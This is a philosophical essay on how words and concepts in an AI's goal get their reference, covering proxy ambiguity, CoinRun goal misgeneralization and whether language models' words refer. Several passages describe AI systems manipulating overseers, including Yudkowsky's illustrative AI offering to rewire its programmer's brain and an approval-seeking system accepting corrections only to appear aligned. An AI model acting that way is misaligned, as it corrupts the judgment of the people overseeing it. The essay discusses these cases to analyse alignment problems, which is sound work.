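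In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, too low for a mortgage. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. The bank tells Lucie that the number represents her creditworthiness, and she reasonably asks what makes it mean that. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same program, trained on different data, could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation.

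The old cases fit at least two accounts of what the score measures. It might measure how likely Lucie is to repay a loan, or what an assessor would have said about her. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her part of town, SmartCredit has probably learned to give them lower scores too. Lucie's score would then be wrong on the first account but accurate on the second.

The same ambiguity can affect what a system does. In work published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had fitted all the training levels equally well.

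Designers can add levels with the coin in the middle, or examples of diamonds that look like coal and glass that looks like diamond, but this only rules out the proxies they have thought of. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose that a limited set of human answers to factual questions were enough to fix the right translation between our concepts and an AI's, and that the right translation depended on our values. If the answers didn't contain the information about our values, it would presumably have to come from the rule the system uses to go beyond its examples. Haslanger's default, the most objective type, is a rule of this kind, but a machine's default may not agree with ours.

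Concepts can also start out too vague to settle later cases. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is wondering whether to eat meat. A helpful answer would address what he cares about, which may be whether animals can be harmed in a way that matters morally. The essay suggests that a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so a goal that uses the concept may work well at first but become ambiguous as the system learns more.

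One reader objected that talk of moral status is about as confused as talk of souls. Another asked whether an AI could score each plan on every interpretation of its goal and choose the plan whose worst score is highest. If one plan scores 9 on one interpretation and 1 on another, and a second plan scores 6 on both, the AI would choose the second. This is a cautious policy for a vague goal, but it assumes that the right interpretation is among those the AI considers. *Ontology identification* prefers that the AI ask its programmers which interpretation they meant.

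### Choosing the rule of reference

Ordinary speakers inherit the rule M that connects their words to the world, so a philosopher who says that "marriage" already included same-sex couples has to show what the rule was, while an AI designer can make one up. She can stipulate that "diamond", in her system's goal, covers any nuclei with six protons bonded in the right pattern, whatever the word means in English. Nobody can accuse her of selecting her paradigms to suit her conclusion, because selecting them is her job. She has the freedom Carnap gave zoologists, and has to justify her choice only by its consequences.

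In practice her freedom has limits. If she trains a system, she chooses the examples and the training method, but the system may end up with a different rule from the one she had in mind. If her rule mentions her own concepts, as in "whatever the programmers mean by 'diamond'", it will be only as definite as those concepts.

A designer should be especially careful about letting later approval determine the goal. Temporal externalism already raises a worry about propaganda when the speakers are human. An AI whose goal is whatever its programmers eventually endorse has a reason to influence what they endorse. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote to illustrate this, a programmer leads an AI to conclude that its real goal is his satisfaction with its goal system, and the AI offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. Demski describes the same incentive in systems that are still learning what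 people value, since they could make people's values easier to satisfy. Jackman would discount changes of mind that people did not make for good reasons. A designer could try to do the same, but she would have to get the system to tell good reasons from bad ones.

### Whether language models' words refer

If a language model's word "diamond" already refers to diamonds, designers may be able to state a goal in English and rely on the word's history to fix its reference. Sceptics reply that such a model has only processed text, so nothing connects its words to the world.

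Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with an example. Some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a student who has read this sentence but knows nothing else about Peano, sends it in a text message. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano. The ants have said nothing, because their marks lack the history that connects Luke's use of the name, through other speakers, to Peano. The text that goes into a language model has this kind of history too, so the model's words may refer even though it has had no direct contact with mathematicians or diamonds.

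They don't claim to have proved that language models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which may require at least a minimal intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether a model can have that intention.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke's account requires every speaker in the chain to intend to use the word with the same reference as the person they learned it from, and argues that history alone doesn't determine a referent. Every causal path from the word "water" back to H2O also leads back to oxygen, so the path can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen. Appealing to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because they use "water" more or less strictly depending on whether they are filling a bath or running an isotope-sensitive experiment.

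The point about oxygen is a good objection to a theory on which causal history alone determines reference. It is less clear that it counts against language models. English speakers have managed to refer to water and not to oxygen, perhaps because they were naming a liquid. A model that takes over their word could take over its referent too, without having to settle again which of the two it refers to. It is harder to say what counts as taking over a word, and there Ostertag's point about intentions still applies. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

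Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a language model's words can refer even if the model has no mental states. On his view, names and many other words can inherit their reference from the texts the model is trained on. Cappelen and Dever also defend reference in AI systems, but they think externalists have modelled their theories too closely on human beings and need to revise them before applying them to AI.

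### Referring to a thing and caring about it

Even if language models' words refer just as ours do, this doesn't show that a system built from one will pursue what the words in its instructions refer to. A reader of *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argued that language models are already expert at working out what people mean, even by "vampire" or "unicorn". If so, that would help a great deal with finding diamonds in an AI's model, but the designers would still have to make the AI pursue diamonds.

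Conversely, a machine could reliably collect diamonds without representing them in any way we would recognise as a concept, just as a bee finds nectar without having a word for it.

Yudkowsky's proposal therefore requires that the AI's concept refer to Friendliness, and that the AI pursue Friendliness rather than the typed approval that usually comes with it. How the system uses the word and which corrections it accepts are evidence of the first. They are weaker evidence of the second, because a system aiming only at approval would also have good reason to accept corrections. A more informative test is to separate the goal from its usual sign and see which one the system pursues, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.
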